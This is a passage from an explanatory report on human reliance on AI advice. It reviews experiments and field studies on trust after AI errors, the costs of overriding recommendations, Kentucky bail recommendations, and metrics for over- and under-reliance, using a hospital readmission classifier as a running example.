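The two results conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human forecaster. Doctors might likewise welcome a new classifier, then turn against it after seeing its first mistakes.

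Doctors may also be less willing than the public to trust an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. They also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

### More errors, and errors on easy tasks

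Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to the number of errors an AI tool makes and the difficulty of the tasks it fails on. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. For some participants the failures were on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. The computer drew a random price each time, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

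| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Break-even bid at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid less when the tool made more errors. The right-hand column gives the value of using the tool, calculated from the reward and the error rates. Between the top and bottom rows, this value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and they may have expected worse results than in the demonstration. That would help explain why bids were low, but it is a weaker explanation for why they fell so little.

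Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to reduce trust more than errors on hard tasks, because a tool that fails on something simple looks unpredictable. Average bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference that is not statistically significant. But trust can shift between types of task without changing the average bid. Someone who noticed that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones.

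Two secondary results suggest that the type of error did matter to some people. Errors on easy tasks lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did, even though their bids hardly differed. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy-task errors bid less than those who had seen five hard-task errors. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The researchers now propose that people can accept errors in unexpected places if the pattern is easy to see, and they suggest testing this with patterns that are harder to notice.

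### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can check a classifier on every kind of case, so people use how it does on some cases to judge how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

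For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, it was more often because of a wrong answer. Vafa and colleagues trained a program on the participants' responses, and it predicted that people would revise a belief 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The questions' difficulty also seemed to matter. A correct answer to a basic question about colour did little for people's confidence in the model's ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer was likely to change their view of that ability.

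It is sensible to judge a person's ability by whether they can do easy problems, since someone who cannot do them can rarely do hard ones. This works less well for AI systems. In one example, a language model correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match and then failed on an almost identical problem.

Because of such surprises, a more capable system can lead to worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one system that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second system solve an advanced problem may trust it with all of mathematics and get more wrong answers than a user who trusts the first system only with arithmetic.

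To look for this effect, they compared eight language models with the beliefs their program predicted for users. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, ranked first at matching those beliefs when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, but last when they needed 99%. At 99%, however, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that ranking is weak evidence.

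People also seem to expect an AI system to be about equally good at everything. Kelly and colleagues drew their trivia from art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Workers assumed that a partner who was good at one topic would be good at the others, and they assumed this much more strongly about AI partners than about human ones. In fact, both kinds of partner had scores that varied across topics in similar ways. After four rounds of feedback on each topic, workers' estimates for the AI still clustered around its overall average. In the hospital, a doctor who thinks this way would respond to mistakes about older patients by trusting the classifier somewhat less for everyone, and would then trust it too much for older patients and too little for younger ones.

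### How long distrust lasts

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to follow trust over time. Players saw 60 questions, each with an AI system's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. After ten normal questions, some players saw a run of confident wrong answers before the AI went back to normal.

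| Confident errors in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 188 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 193 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 158 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 147 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 118 |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five errors, bets were more than a cent lower and had not recovered by the end of the game. Players partly recovered their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who had seen nine errors judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after that, but they still bet cautiously and so won less.

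A low bet in this game means that players doubt their own ability to tell whether the AI is right, probably because the displayed confidence has misled them before. If they thought the AI was wrong, they could bet that its answer was wrong. Some caution was reasonable, since nobody told the players that the AI had gone back to normal. The game took about seven minutes, so the experiment cannot show how a doctor would feel a month later. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction.

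Underconfidence harmed trust less than overconfidence did. After the AI gave five right answers with low confidence, players won 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 when neither had happened.

Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. In a further version, the AI made its confident errors only on mathematics or only on trivia. Players noticed the difference, but their bets still fell by 0.53 cents on the unaffected kind, more than half the 0.94-cent drop on the affected kind.

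### Confidence in oneself

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied the role of self-confidence among 23 experienced quiz players, who played 24 matches in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. In about half of these cases, the players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, and they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases.

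Stronger players have better reason to be confident, but they did not necessarily use the AI better. One strong team stuck to its own answers too often, a weak one gave them up too readily, and teams of middling ability struck the best balance. There were only nine teams, so this is weak evidence.

Self-confidence may also be harder to correct than trust. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw the real scores revised their estimates of their partners but barely changed their estimates of themselves. They still predicted similar scores for themselves and their partners when the partners were much less accurate. A doctor who is as slow to revise her estimate of her own accuracy could learn how accurate the classifier is for older patients and still misjudge whether to override it.

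Gor and colleagues also studied delegation, in which people decide whether to let an AI system act before they have seen its answer. On other questions, an AI teammate could answer on the team's behalf, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. To prevent this, teams could mute the teammate for the rest of the game. The teammate's recent accuracy best predicted whether they muted it, but teams also muted up to 30% more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the AI systems were weaker. Compared with a strategy with perfect foresight, 73% of mutings came too late and 18% too early. Muting still helped eight of the nine teams.

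These players learned more about their AI teammates than the trivia workers did. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams picked the right answer 27% of the time at first and 75% later in the tournament. The players were enthusiasts who could discuss each suggestion and read its explanation, which makes them more like a hospital team than like someone working alone on Mechanical Turk.

### Working out one person's pattern

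The most direct way to learn where a doctor trusts the classifier is to ask. The hospital could show the doctor a sample of past patients and ask how likely the classifier and the doctor each are to be right about each patient. Comparing the average answers for younger and older patients gives a rough picture of the doctor's mental model. But people's answers and actions can differ, as they did in Anthis and colleagues' study, so the hospital also needs to look at the doctor's decisions.

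When the doctor judges first and the classifier disagrees, the share of cases in which the doctor switches is an estimate of the doctor's acceptance probability. If the doctor and the classifier have the accuracies in the readmission example and make mistakes independently, they would disagree about 111 younger patients and 144 older ones. Suppose the doctor switches for 89 of the younger patients and 43 of the older ones.

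| | Disagreements | Doctor switches | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 111 | 89 | 80% |
| Older patients | 144 | 43 | 30% |
| All patients | 255 | 132 | 52% |

The separate figures show that the doctor clearly distinguishes by age, and in the right direction. The overall figure of 52% alone would suggest that the doctor can't decide whether to trust the classifier. Such estimates need plenty of cases. With only 20 disagreements, the estimate for a doctor whose true acceptance probability is 30% could easily fall anywhere from 10% to 50%.

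The figures don't show whether the doctor overrides the classifier out of distrust, self-confidence or because there is time to spare. The answers to the two questions about accuracy help distinguish distrust from self-confidence.

One can also check whether people override the classifier more often when it is wrong. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those. Their figures imply that the advice was right in roughly 75% of all trials, and that participants overrode about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had only a limited sense of where the errors were. More detailed advice and explanations changed how often participants overrode the classifier but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

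Kelly and colleagues offer a more formal method, which adapts item response theory, used by examiners to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from test scores. In the theory's simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends on *a* − *d*, the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. In the common logistic version, a difference of 0 means a 50% chance and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

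Kelly and colleagues replaced real scores with the scores people predicted for their partners. The method then estimates how able a person thinks the partner is and how hard they think each set of questions is for that partner. They compared a version with one perceived ability per partner to a version with a separate perceived ability for each topic, fitting both to the earlier rounds and testing them on the last four sets. The version with separate abilities predicted people's estimates better, so the workers distinguished between topics, though they underestimated how much an AI partner's ability varied.

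Both the table and this method require someone to choose the kinds of case in advance. If a doctor's trust depends on whether patients take their tablets, sorting patients by age won't show this.

Another approach is to predict each decision from the person's history. Dhuliawala and colleagues predicted whether players in their betting game would agree with the AI. Always guessing the more common response was right 69% of the time. Using the AI's displayed confidence raised this to 82%, and a neural network that also used the player's earlier decisions reached 85%. History helped more in predicting the size of the bet, cutting the average error from 2.9 cents to 1.8. The players had no knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answers, so a hospital using this approach would also have to record how sure the doctor was before seeing the recommendation.

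## Count what an override costs

A doctor can suspect that the classifier is wrong about a patient and still accept its recommendation. Working the case out might take ten minutes she doesn't have, or she might have to explain herself if she overrode the advice and the patient came back. To infer trust from decisions, we therefore need to know what an override costs. There are three kinds of cost, and they don't all push people toward the same decision.

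| Cost | When the person pays it | What it encourages | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working the case out (λ) | On overriding advice seen before judging | Accepting | Time the work, or find out what people would give up to avoid it |
| Reconciling (α) | Whenever advice contradicts a judgment already made | Ignoring the tool | Compare the time spent on disagreements with and without the advice on screen |
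| Penalty for going against advice | Usually when an override turns out badly | Accepting | Add a recommendation without adding information, and see whether decisions change |

A doctor can avoid λ by accepting the advice, but that doesn't avoid α, because she has to weigh the contradiction before she knows whether to accept. She can avoid α only by not looking at the advice or by dismissing it without thought.

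### The effort of working a case out

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 731 participants, on whether people accept wrong advice to save effort. Online workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The experiments varied the size of the maze, the form of the AI's explanation and the pay.

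| Change | Effect on accepting wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Medium maze (25 × 25) instead of a small one (10 × 10), no explanation | Rose |
| AI's route highlighted, small or medium maze | No clear change |
| AI's route highlighted, large maze (50 × 50) | Fell |
| Route written out ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted, medium or large maze | Rose |
| 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, large maze | Fell |

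When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall, so a participant could catch the mistake by following the highlighted line. This saved a lot of effort in a large maze but little in a small one, which was easy to solve anyway. Some people got a written list of moves instead, which was hard to follow, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. In the version that made mistakes most obvious, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people tried it.

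The effort of overriding a recommendation therefore depends on what the screen shows as well as on the case. A doctor who can check a recommendation quickly doesn't have to work out the whole case before rejecting it. But Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where anyone can check a route against the walls, and a readmission forecast has nothing similar to check against. They also gave participants perfect explanations, which real classifiers don't provide, and some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made the effort seem smaller.

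The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up to save effort. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving one with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice, to find the amount at which the person would be equally happy with either option. Someone equally happy with 70 credits and an explanation or 100 credits without one values the saved effort at 30 credits. In the medium maze, participants valued highlighted routes at about 19 credits more than written ones, or roughly 2 cents. A hospital could use the same method with larger sums.

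The result for pay agrees with the threshold formula, in which effort matters less as mistakes become more serious. Other evidence on stakes is mixed. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found only a trend toward people deferring more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher. Participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. In a further experiment with 853 people who could not choose whether to get advice, money made those who received advice more accurate. The results may conflict because higher stakes make a right answer more valuable but also make people more afraid of being wrong on their own.

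### Advice under time pressure

Time pressure should lead people to accept more recommendations, because each minute of work matters more. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) with 316 online workers, who chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a clock that allowed about a minute per alien. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for people without the clock, and the figure after it is for people with the clock.

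| | Seconds per alien | Wrong or second-best advice accepted | Average score (best medicine = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 → 44 | | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Own judgment first | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |

People who saw the advice first accepted much more bad advice when they had to hurry. But their scores barely fell, while the scores of people without advice fell sharply, so accepting more was a reasonable response to time pressure.

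The average hides differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two groups by how often they accepted bad advice. Under time pressure, those who accepted it more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Those who accepted it less often did about equally well either way and were usually faster with advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to accept bad advice in the first half of the session predicted what they did in the second.

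In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people each worked both with and without the clock, and the team found no significant rise in overreliance. Participants who started with the clock kept up their pace after it was removed. Similarly, hospital doctors might come out of a busy winter still accepting advice at the rate they adopted when they were short of time.

Experts also rely on advice more under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found this among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Even with a time limit, their own first estimate influenced their final answer slightly more than the AI's did. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in about 7% of cases. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the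 resulting errors larger. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

### The effort of reconciling advice with a judgment

Time pressure can instead make people rely less on advice if they have already made up their minds. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the advice less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for emergency medicine, describes earlier research with the same pattern. Weighing a first answer against advice that contradicts it takes effort, which people can avoid by keeping the answer.

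Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, put this effort into a formula. When advice contradicts a person's judgment,

expected loss = *P* × (loss if the recommendation stands) + (1 − *P*) × (loss if the person's answer stands) + α,

where *P* is the acceptance probability. The person pays α whether or not they switch. If the advice agrees with the person, or the system gives none, the loss is simply that of the person's own answer.

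A contradiction is therefore worth its cost only if

*P* × (value of correcting a mistake) × (chance the advice is right − chance the person is right) > α.

In the readmission example, correcting a mistake is worth 4. The table uses the acceptance probabilities from the previous section and assumes that, within each age group, the doctor is as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice.

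| | Disagreements | Advice right | Doctor right | Acceptance probability | Average gain per disagreement, before α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 111 | 77% | 23% | 80% | 1.73 |
| Older patients | 144 | 29% | 71% | 30% | −0.50 |

Over all 255 disagreements, the advice is worth 120 units, so it has a net benefit as long as α is below about 0.47. A doctor who switched equally often in both age groups would gain nothing, because the corrected mistakes among younger patients would exactly offset the new mistakes among older ones. Considering each contradiction would be wasted effort, so this doctor would do better to ignore the tool. People who can't tell where a classifier is reliable may have good reason not to use it.

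Radiologists at a major US hospital largely ignored some of their AI tools. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of three departments there that used AI in assessing breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgment without giving reasons, which left the radiologist less certain. Only one department's radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. They made a practice of questioning the results and relating them to their own findings, which radiologists in the other two departments did not do.

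We would expect this if reconciling takes so much effort that people stop trying. But the departments had different tools and tasks, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to effort.

Wolczynski and colleagues point out that having two radiologists read every image improves accuracy, but that US hospitals have not widely adopted the practice because it doubles the cost of reading.

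Direct measurements of how long reconciling takes are less clear. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, people under time pressure took 11 seconds longer per puzzle when they answered first and then saw advice than when they got no advice. In the earlier experiment, the difference was 15 seconds. Without time pressure, the differences were too small and uncertain to show that answering first took longer. These averages include puzzles on which the AI agreed with the person. If half the puzzles produced a disagreement and only those took longer, each disagreement would have added an average of 22 seconds in the main experiment.

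Total time may also stay the same even when people spend it differently. Swaroop and colleagues note that the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment took about as long whichever order they worked in. They also cite Levy and colleagues' study, in which people annotating clinical notes spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. Extra time suggests that reconciling one's own judgment with the AI's takes effort, but it doesn't show that people did it well.

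The time spent resolving disagreements with a system adds up fastest when it raises many warnings. Suppose a prescribing system flags 200 of a hospital's prescriptions in a day, two of the warnings matter, and checking each one takes 30 seconds. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, or 50 minutes for each real problem. A doctor who can't tell the important warnings from the rest may reasonably click past them all, although the hospital may think preventing a serious error is worth 50 minutes. Even doctors who checked everything perfectly would override 99% of these warnings, so a high override rate alone doesn't show that doctors have stopped paying attention.

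### The penalty for going against a recommendation

A doctor who overrides a recommendation may also have to explain why to a manager, a court or a newspaper if the outcome is bad. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person chooses between a cautious action and a risky one, and going against the recommendation carries an extra penalty only if it turns out to be a mistake.

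In the readmission example, enrolling a patient is the cautious action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's loss is 1 for a needless enrolment and 3 for leaving out a patient who returns. The doctor should leave a patient out when the chance of return is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the classifier recommends enrolment, and the doctor expects a personal penalty of 2 if she leaves the patient out and the patient returns. Her limit falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. If she puts the risk at 20% after considering the classifier's advice, she will enrol the patient, even though she thinks leaving the patient out would be better for the hospital.

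The penalty for a wrong override can be much larger in one direction than in the other. A doctor who orders a needless test against advice may have to answer to an insurer, while one who rejects advice and misses a disease may face a malpractice suit. McLaughlin and Spiess add that even without outside penalties, people may be reluctant to override because they treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel a loss relative to it more strongly than an equal gain.

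In their model, a larger penalty makes people follow the recommendation more often and makes decisions worse on average, because people stop acting on information the algorithm doesn't have. In some situations, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

This has an odd consequence for design. If people are too reluctant to override a cautious recommendation, the algorithm should give that recommendation less often, so that fewer cases fall where the penalty distorts the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this for small penalties, under several conditions:

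- Given what both the person and the algorithm know about a case, the private evidence of one is independent of the private evidence of the other.
- A single number can sum up each side's evidence, with higher numbers always meaning more risk.
- Both numbers vary continuously, and the risk changes smoothly with them.
- Without a penalty, there is one clear best cutoff for giving the cautious recommendation.

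Outside these conditions, the best adjustment can go the other way.

Their simplest example shows how large the adjustment might be. The person and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. With the costs of 1 and 3 from above, the best design is as follows.

| Penalty for a wrong override of cautious advice | Best share of cautious recommendations | Average loss |
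|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.188 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.195 |
| Unlimited | 43% | 0.214 |

Without any recommendation, the average loss would be 0.375, so here even distorted advice is much better than none. With an unlimited penalty, making cautious recommendations less often would reduce the loss only slightly, from 0.219 to 0.214. In this example, a hospital would gain more by removing the penalty than by adjusting the advice.

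In this model, an explicit recommendation adds no information for a person who already sees the algorithm's risk estimate, and it can only distort their decision. A change in Kentucky law was close to a test of whether such recommendations affect decisions in practice.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer calls a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, the state used the same checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The checklist gave up to 24 points for things like earlier convictions and missed court dates. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as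 high, and judges heard the level but not the score.

In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. The legislature was therefore asking for far more leniency than judges had shown.

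Albright set out two theories of how recommendations affect judges. If recommendations only inform judges about risk, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. If recommendations also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, lenient decisions should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

In the second theory, a recommendation affects decisions by changing the blame a judge expects. Suppose a judge expects 5 units of blame if a defendant released without money bail commits a crime or misses court, and puts the average downside of setting money bail at 0.5 units. The judge will set money bail when the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, that threshold rises to 20%, and the judge now releases defendants between the two thresholds without money bail, even though the judge's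 estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to those for high-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants just below the boundary between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the law, and found a rise of around 40% for cases near the boundary.

These estimates could be too high, because the law also required officers to report the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out. To measure the effect of that change, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The decisions there suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in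 marginal cases. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 20% would become 26–28%.

Another check used people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Telling a judge that such a defendant is low risk gives the judge almost no new information, yet lenient decisions in this group rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright also left out offences for which the same law had police issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of cases.

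The evidence fits the idea that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Albright told McKay (*Who decides?*, 2025) that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature." A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

The same asymmetry makes Kentucky different from McLaughlin and Spiess's model. In their model, a recommendation works by increasing the penalty for a wrong override. A Kentucky judge who overrode a lenient recommendation had little to fear, because the mistake would stay hidden. The recommendation more likely worked by making acceptance safer for the judge. Both mechanisms raise acceptance, but a hospital could weaken the first by promising not to punish reasonable overrides, and the second by making clear that following the classifier does not excuse a bad decision.

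Albright inferred the role of blame from judges' decisions and did not measure it, so other explanations remain possible. Some judges may have deferred to the legislature out of respect for the law. Others may have learned something about risk, because the label "moderate" doesn't specify how likely misconduct is, and judges could infer from a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants that the legislature thought the danger acceptable. Having to state a reason also takes a little effort, but a few words on the telephone seem too little to explain so large a change.

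Even when recommendations strongly affect decisions, many can fail to change the outcome. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Release differs from a lenient decision because defendants who can pay money bail also go free.

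### Estimating λ and α in a workplace

A hospital can estimate both effort costs by timing a few hundred decisions. The sums of money below are invented.

1. Choose a unit. If a right enrolment decision is worth $100 and a wrong one costs $300, then one unit is $100 and β is 3.
2. Time the work behind an override. Pick cases at random and have doctors work them out in full, then subtract the time it takes to read and accept a recommendation. If the difference is 5 minutes and a doctor's time costs $2 a minute, λ is $10, or 0.1 units.
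3. Time the disagreements. Have doctors record a judgment first, then show the classifier's answer in a random half of the cases and hold it back in the rest until they have finished. The hospital knows the classifier's answer in both halves, so it can compare the cases where the two disagree. If doctors take 2.5 minutes longer when they see the contradiction, α is $5, or 0.05 units. Since a mistake is worth 4 units less than a right decision, 80 contradictions cost as much as one mistake.
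4. Check whether time captures the whole effort. Offer doctors a choice between two kinds of work for different pay or time off, as in the maze experiment, and adjust the offer until they are indifferent.
5. Compare the estimate with what doctors do. If a doctor who is right 85% of the time starts accepting recommendations at 75% confidence, the threshold formula implies that λ is 4 × (0.85 − 0.75), or 0.4.

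In this example, the doctor behaves as if an override were four times as burdensome as expected from the time it takes. She may find the work more tiring than expected for its length, underestimate her own accuracy, or fear blame for a wrong override. If the hospital attributes the whole 0.4 to effort, it could buy a faster records system when it should have changed how it reviews mistakes.

The random assignment in steps 2 and 3 matters because people choose which advice to override. If doctors mostly override on complicated patients, comparing overridden with accepted cases will overstate the burden of an override, because the difference will include the difficulty of those patients. Averaging over all cases makes the estimate of α too low, because the many cases of agreement take less time and bring the average down.

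Estimates also go out of date. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, people without advice took 86 seconds per puzzle at their own pace and 44 against the clock, so a λ timed on a quiet day could be nearly twice the time people spend on a busy one. People were also less accurate when they hurried, so the hospital would have to remeasure the doctors' accuracy as well as their time. A flat rate of $2 a minute also ignores the fact that a delay costs more when an urgent patient is waiting than when the waiting room is empty.

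## Measure whether people rely on the advice too much or too little

A hospital may know in which cases its doctors trust the classifier and how much of a burden overriding it is, without knowing whether they accept the right recommendations. Some ways of checking this use only the hospital's records, while others require knowing what the doctor thought before seeing the advice. These measures can disagree, so a doctor who seems careful on one may seem too trusting on another.

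Suppose Doctor A judges 100 patients, sees the classifier's recommendation for each and then makes a final decision. The numbers are invented.

| Doctor's first answer | Recommendation | Patients | Final decision matches the recommendation | Final decision goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |

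The classifier is right for 75 patients, and the doctor's first answers are right for 65. The final decisions are right for 79 (50 + 20 + 9), which is more than either alone, so there is some synergy.

### Agreement and switching

The crudest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the recommendation / all decisions = 86/100 = 86%

A hospital can calculate this rate from its files without knowing any outcomes. But Doctor A had already reached the same answer as the classifier for 60 of those 86 patients, so the rate depends heavily on how often the doctor's own answer matches the classifier's.

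The switching rate leaves those patients out:

switching rate = switches to the recommendation / first answers that contradict it = 26/40 = 65%

This is the doctor's average acceptance probability, but it doesn't measure whether the doctor was right to switch. Doctor B could give the same first answers as Doctor A and also switch 26 times, but to 16 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. The two doctors would have the same agreement and switching rates, but Doctor B would make only 71 right decisions, fewer than the classifier alone.

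### Right and wrong recommendations

Once the hospital knows the outcomes, it can separate right recommendations from wrong ones. For Doctor A, counting every match as an acceptance, the result is:

| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 70 | 5 |
| Recommendation wrong | 16 | 9 |

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations = 16/25 = 64%

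underreliance rate = right recommendations overridden / all right recommendations = 5/75 = 7%

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of table to show that an acceptance rate alone reveals little about accuracy. If seven of ten recommendations are right and a person accepts seven, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they accept. Someone who chose the seven at random would average 58%.

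The acceptance rate limits how accurate a person's decisions can be. On yes-or-no questions, a person who accepts less than (2 × the classifier's accuracy − 100%) of its recommendations cannot be more accurate than the classifier. That minimum is 50% for a classifier that is 75% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate.

Schoeffer and colleagues also score how well people choose at a given acceptance rate:

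*Q* = (actual accuracy − worst possible accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − worst possible accuracy)

Doctor A overrides 14 recommendations. The doctor's accuracy would have been 61% if all 14 recommendations had been right, and 89% if all 14 had been wrong. It was actually 79%, so *Q* is (79 − 61)/(89 − 61), or 0.64. *Q* is hard to compare between people with different acceptance rates, because the average *Q* from random choice depends on the rate. It would be 0.25 at Doctor A's rate, but 0.5 for someone who accepted half of the recommendations.

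Measuring only the accuracy of people's decisions can hide opposite changes in how often they accept advice. In one hypothetical example, people accept half the advice of a 70% accurate system at random, and so are right half the time. One kind of explanation lowers their acceptance rate to 30%, and all the advice they accept is right. Another raises it to 90%, and they are wrong every time they override the system. Their accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

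The table of right and wrong advice also doesn't show whether people would have made the same mistakes without the advice. Of the 16 wrong recommendations that Doctor A accepted, 10 matched the doctor's own mistake.

### Using the first answer

To find out what the advice changed, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the cases where the person's first answer contradicts it:

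relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the advice is right and the first answer wrong = 20/25 = 80%

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the advice is wrong and the first answer right = 9/15 = 60%

Both percentages would be 100% for someone who always chose correctly between the two answers. Together they also show whether there is synergy, which here requires more useful overrides than harmful ones. Doctor A made nine useful overrides (60% of 15) and five harmful ones (20% of 25). Some researchers instead report a single figure, accuracy after initial disagreement, which for Doctor A is (20 + 9)/40, or 72.5%.

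Readers need to check the denominator of a reported "overreliance rate". Doctor A's rate is 64% if the denominator is all wrong advice, 40% (6/15) if it is only the wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer, and 15% (6/40) if it is all disagreements, as in the formula in Raees and Papangelis's review. Their formula for underreliance gives Doctor A 12.5% (5/40).

Schemmer and colleagues warn that asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may make them stick to that answer, so they look more self-reliant than they are when they see the advice first. Where doctors normally see the advice first, the researchers suggest estimating the missing first answers from cases that people have solved without advice.

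### Telling right advice from wrong

A doctor who becomes more willing to accept advice will accept more right recommendations and more wrong ones. Relative AI reliance then rises and relative self-reliance falls, although the doctor is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, provides separate measures of the doctor's willingness to accept advice and ability to tell good advice from bad.

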